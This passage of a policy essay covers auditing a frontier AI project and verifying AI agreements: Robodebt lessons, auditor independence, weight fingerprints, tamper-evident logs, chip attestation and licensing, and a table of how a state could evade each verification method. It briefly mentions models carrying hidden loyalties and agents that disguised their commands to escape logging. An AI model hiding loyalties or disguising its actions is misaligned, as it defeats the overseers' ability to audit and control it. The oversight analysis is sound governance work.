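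The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The social services department gave dishonest and false information in response to the Ombudsman's questions, according to Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman*. The article's account comes from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry which found in 2023 that three senior officials were involved in the deception.

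The Ombudsman's report avoided a clear statement on whether the robodebt scheme was legal. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the Royal Commission concluded the Ombudsman's inquiry "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's defenders a way to deflect criticism. The Commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office, because the acting Ombudsman had taken none of the available steps to settle the legal question. It thought he should still have included a draft passage about the question.

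*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), as extracted in the *Tasmanian Times*, describes other checks as similarly ineffective, including the office that coordinates government legal services. A frontier project with five overseers could have the same problem if all five relied on one department's summary.

In NACC (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. But the commission lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence, partly because some admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Officials who expect a finding to take nine years and lead to no prosecution have little reason to fear an auditor.

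An auditor of a frontier AI project should therefore obtain original records instead of the project's description of them, and ask junior staff the same questions as their managers. The audit report should have a section on what the auditor could not establish. If the Ombudsman had written in 2017 that the department had not shown the scheme to be lawful, ministers could hardly have cited his report to defend it. A competent lawyer could have answered the question of whether the scheme was lawful. An official would have much more room to mislead an auditor about a model's hidden abilities.

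### Would access endanger secrets?

Every auditor who learns how a project protects its weights is another person a spy could recruit. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across many kinds of suppliers, so the risk from an individual auditor was probably small. But few of those firms held anything as valuable as a frontier model, so the risk may be higher for an AI project.

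They also cite the 2019 theft of Capital One's customer data and write that an Amazon Web Services insider had found the weakness during a compliance review. US prosecutors described her as a former employee who had scanned for badly configured accounts. The case is better evidence about the danger of people with inside knowledge than about auditors.

Attackers also target auditors' own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A state project would attract more capable attackers, so it should never put its secrets on an auditor's equipment.

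Fairly ordinary security measures can protect sensitive material during an audit. The project can vet auditors as carefully as its own staff, have them read documents in a guarded room, and log every file they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary is a poor substitute for the material if the project controls the system that writes it. Few auditors need a copy of the model's weights, since they can test the model on the project's machines.

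This still leaves some risk, which a government should compare with the risk of having no audit. Auditors may create security holes, but they may also find them, which is why banks and cloud companies routinely let private reviewers inspect their defences. The stronger worry is that the project will use secrecy to hide bad news. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public helps protect against this. In a classified project, the board and the responsible committees of Congress should also receive the full report on the same day as the director.

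### Do paid auditors go easy?

An auditor whose client can replace her has a reason to be lenient. For example, in 2017 the department that ran the Robodebt scheme hired the consultancy PwC to help with its operational problems. PwC collected its fee but never delivered its final report, and the department did not insist on it.

The best evidence comes from factory inspections in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

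The experiment shows that auditors' leniency depends on their terms of employment, which a government can change. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Inspectors could also check a chimney reading by measuring again, and there is not yet such a simple way to measure a model's loyalty.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. Finally, they want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

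An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the organization it audits. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing to carry it out. It depended mainly on OpenAI's goodwill, because it needed the company to give it access. An auditor of a state project should therefore have a right to enter and an independent salary, so that the project's leaders cannot withhold access or pay. Congress could pay into a fund several years ahead, and GAO could choose each auditor by lot from an accredited list and have a second team repeat a tenth of the checks.

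## Technical proof of compliance, and verification by other countries

Even an auditor with a right of entry and an independent salary has to trust the staff on some points, such as whether the model they show her is the one in use and whether anyone has altered a log. Records and devices can reduce how much she has to take on trust. They matter even more to a rival government, which has little reason to believe the staff.

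### Fingerprints of the weights

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one of an AI model's billions of weights produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work back from the fingerprint to the file.

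Suppose an outside team has searched a model for hidden loyalties, and the military is about to receive it:

1. The team calculates the fingerprint on a computer that the project does not control.
2. It gives copies to the board, GAO and the congressional committees that oversee the project. The string reveals nothing about the weights, so it could even be public.
3. Before anyone switches the model on, a security officer from another department calculates the fingerprint of the delivered files.
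4. Each holder compares the result with their own copy.

A match proves that the military received exactly the files the team examined. Several parties need copies because a director who held the only copy could replace it along with the model.

A matching fingerprint does not show that the model was sound when the fingerprint was taken. If an engineer built in a hidden loyalty and the team missed it, every party's fingerprint will still match. The match also covers only stored files, so an operator could show the approved files while running others. The model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, tools and filters, so these need fingerprints too.

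A mismatch can be innocent, because engineers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run. They should then send the compressed version back to the team for testing, since compression can change how the model behaves.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The same technique can protect records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, which links the entries in a chain. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hard-to-falsify audit trails as one way to check developers' claims, and adds that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

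Suppose a model reaches stage 17 of a simulated network attack in March, one stage above the pause threshold. Staff log the score, and that night the system sends the latest fingerprint to the board and GAO. In June, someone changes the 17 to a 15. This changes the fingerprint of the March entry and of every entry after it. When an auditor recalculates the chain, the March fingerprint no longer matches the one the board received. Without that outside copy, the project could have recalculated the whole chain and shown her a forged log with no inconsistencies.

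If an entry has only a few possible values, such as "pass" or "fail", an outsider can calculate the fingerprint of each value and see which one matches. The system should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint.

The log proves that nobody has changed an entry since the outsiders received its fingerprint, but the entry may have been false from the start. Staff could have typed 15 in March, or a model could have disguised its commands, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Test equipment should therefore write scores directly to the log. Auditors still need outside evidence to find events that nobody logged.

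### Chips that report or limit their own use

Some AI chips can produce a signed report of the software they are running. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. At start-up, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its software and signs it with that key, and an auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which combines such reports with protection for data while it is in use.

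A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software. The auditor must still judge whether the software is harmless, and she learns nothing about chips not on her list. The proof fails if someone extracts the chip's key or the manufacturer left a backdoor.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes three other mechanisms that would limit what chips can do. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence. A "fixed set" restricts which chips can connect to one another, so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster. Flexible hardware-enabled mechanisms, or FlexHEGs, would be programmable devices that enforce many kinds of rules and block forbidden work.

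Licensing could make the board's consent a technical requirement as well as a legal one. The project's chips might need a new licence every 30 days, signed with keys that board members hold, and training would stop if the members did not sign. A president could order engineers to remove the mechanism, but many people would have to help and some might refuse. The keys would also create a danger, because a thief or a rogue official could use them to shut the project down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, a licence could need three of five members' keys.

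### A promise to a rival state

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* argues that a deal needs a way for rivals to check on each other. It cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

Nuclear inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data centre offers no such physical evidence of how it is being used. The same chips can answer users' questions one day and train a new model the next.

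Counting AI chips is easier than supervising their use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a registry that gives every chip a number, records each change of owner and lets inspectors check a random selection. Inspectors could use the registry to look up where chips should be, but they would still have to find out what the chips are being used for.

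Verification also has to work without revealing secrets, since neither government will show its best model to the other. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard together. Devices at the data centre of the state being checked would record fingerprints of its code and model weights. That state would then send the actual files, encrypted, to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that the fingerprints match and run the other state's tests. Only the results would leave the centre. Each side would have to trust that the equipment has no hidden way to send data out and that the tests do not secretly copy the model.

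### Is this cluster training a frontier model?

Suppose a state has agreed to pause frontier training. It declares a cluster of 100,000 chips and says the chips only run existing models for users. The table covers the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, along with satellites, chip records and site inspections.

| Method | What it would show | How the state could defeat it |
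|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | The site exists, and roughly how much power it uses | Use the declared site for forbidden work, which looks the same from outside |
| Chip records | How many chips the state should have | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| Site inspections | The declared chips are present and the seals are intact | Move the work elsewhere, or wait until the inspectors leave |
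| Power meters inside the site | Whether power use has the rhythm of training | Disguise the rhythm, probably at some cost in speed |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Whether a sample of the work matches the declared model | Route data around the taps |
| Reports from the chips | Which software the chips loaded | Tamper with the chips or exploit a flaw in them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff accounts agree | Tell few people, and threaten those who know |
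| Intelligence | Orders, plans or sites that the state did not declare | Keep the programme small and well hidden |

Power meters can detect training because the chips in a training run usually compute in step and then exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall regularly. Power use is less regular when the chips serve users, whose requests arrive less evenly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter can find training hidden among declared work, despite many kinds of disguise. Over a long run, the test caught most hidden training within a day.

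That result covers synchronous training, in which the chips work in step. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect, because much of the computation is the model attempting tasks, which resembles ordinary use. This gap matters because most of the company pauses of 2026 stopped reinforcement learning.

Network taps can catch false declarations about what a cluster is computing. The inspector picks a few of the cluster's answers at random and has a trusted computer run the declared model on the same inputs. If the answers match, apart from tiny rounding differences, the declared model probably produced them. The inspector then adds up the computation that the declared work required and compares it with what 100,000 chips could have done.

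Her margin of error determines what the state can hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole cluster performs 4 × 10^19. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The time to reach it depends on the share of the cluster that the state can use without detection:

| Share of the cluster hidden | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
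| 100% | 29 days |
| 10% | 9½ months |
| 1% | 8 years |

With current algorithms, then, an inspector who can account for 99% of the computation seems to leave little room for cheating. If algorithms became five times as efficient, the state could train an equally capable model with a fifth of the computation, and the eight years would shrink to about 19 months. A long pause therefore needs limits that tighten as algorithms improve.

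Combining methods helps because they have different weaknesses. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching the hidden run and failed independently, the chance that at least one caught it would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But a secret site would evade the meters, taps and inspections all at once, so the inspectors also need chip records and intelligence to look for chips the state never declared.

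A complete shutdown would be much easier to verify. Idle chips use little power, and inspectors could disconnect and seal them. But the state would lose all the services the cluster provides, which might be acceptable for a 30-day emergency pause but probably not for a year.

### How close the tools are

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in their success. Its pilot, on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, combines network taps with software that recomputes a model's outputs. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with racks of older H100 chips. A government-funded team attacks the verification mechanisms there, controls the test plan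 and publishes its results, including failures.

| Method | State of the work in 2025 and 2026 | Forecast from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Simple, and other fields already use them | Some assurance with little preparation |
| Power meters | Successful detection experiments | Open |
| Network taps and recomputation | A one-rack pilot and designs for larger systems | Perhaps several months of focused work |
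| Security features in existing chips | On sale, but researchers still need to test them against very skilled attackers | Rapid adoption possible |
| New mechanisms inside chips | Proposals and research | Several years before enough chips have them |
| Neutral data centre | A proposal | A few years, with serious effort |

The forecasts come from Baker and colleagues and from Harack and colleagues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one of the larger designs, a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would fingerprint all the traffic so that inspectors could check it later, but the design is still a schematic. Researchers are also recording the current that H200 chips draw during training, ordinary use, and training hidden in ordinary use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026)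 uses such recordings.

Scaling up from one rack to a whole data centre could expose new problems, and its cost is unclear. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of their network scheme as an open question.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that a compelling FlexHEG prototype would take around 18 months of concerted research. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) dates a major FlexHEG report, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, to April 2025. If the 18 months began then, they ended in October 2026. The pilots that Amodo describes check what chips have done, but a FlexHEG would also block forbidden work. No public prototype seems to do this convincingly.

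The delay does not show that the idea is unworkable, because the estimate assumed a concerted effort and a few small teams hardly amount to one. A government should still not plan on having FlexHEGs by a particular date. Even after a good prototype exists, installing the device in hundreds of thousands of machines and persuading a rival to trust it would be slower work.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

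In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements from a distance.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The scientists used both hydrodynamic and seismic methods. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

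The precedent shows that rivals can develop tools together while they still compete, and that starting late causes problems. Project Vela, a US programme to improve the detection of nuclear tests, is a better model for AI because it began in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. But both nuclear methods measured explosions, which are harder to disguise as routine work than a training run.

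An AI version of the experiment could be fairly cheap. Each country would lend the other a small cluster with no secrets on it, and the hosts would try to hide a training run from the visitors' instruments. Both countries would learn which instruments work before either had to rely on them.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a US national laboratory to lead such work, and suggests Sandia, which already researches remote sensing and verification. The programme would be separate from the AGI project and need less secrecy. This is sensible, because foreign engineers have to examine a device before their government will trust it. She also hopes to involve similar efforts abroad, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI project.

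Her proposal to develop chip mechanisms through a defence contract with Nvidia is less convincing. China would have good reason to distrust a control device that an American company had built for the Pentagon, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. External devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could make or inspect together. A laboratory with a limited budget should probably start with external devices.

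### Is a useful agreement possible now?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify some agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project. They do not think states could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues similarly think that a determined state could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

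Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one of their verification layers, including interviews or whistleblower programmes, could verify compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on people too unreliable to be the basis of an agreement, although they value them as a second check. How well these methods work probably depends on the country, since an engineer who reports a violation to a foreign inspector may risk prison or worse.

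Whether verification deters cheating also depends on what a state could gain by it. Suppose inspectors have a 70% chance of catching a secret training run. A state that cares only about its own advantage will cheat if the gain from success is more than about 2.3 times the loss from exposure (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Today's imperfect methods might deter cheating that brings a lead of only a few months, but even a 99% chance of detection may not deter cheating that brings permanent dominance, because the gain could be more than 99 times the loss. War on the Rocks similarly considers an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

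I think the two countries could usefully agree now to declare their largest data centres and warn each other before very large runs. The agreement would be worthwhile even if it missed some violations, because neither side would give up much. But a long pause between states that both expect a decisive advantage would need external devices that have survived years of skilled attacks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends, based on the nuclear treaties, building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

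### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the US and China have barely reached verification. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention checking each other's compliance. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced models. Sharing these methods would help with verification later, because two countries cannot check a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure them.

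Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise is especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of effort, because armed forces will not let a rival inspect the software in their weapons.

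China also has no single body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The roadmap predicts that one to two years of work will produce a mixture of technical exchanges and political oversight rather than a single arms-control treaty. Researchers from the two countries are already working together on the technical side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn shared goals into claims that each side could check, and calls for further research and testing with both governments and the companies.
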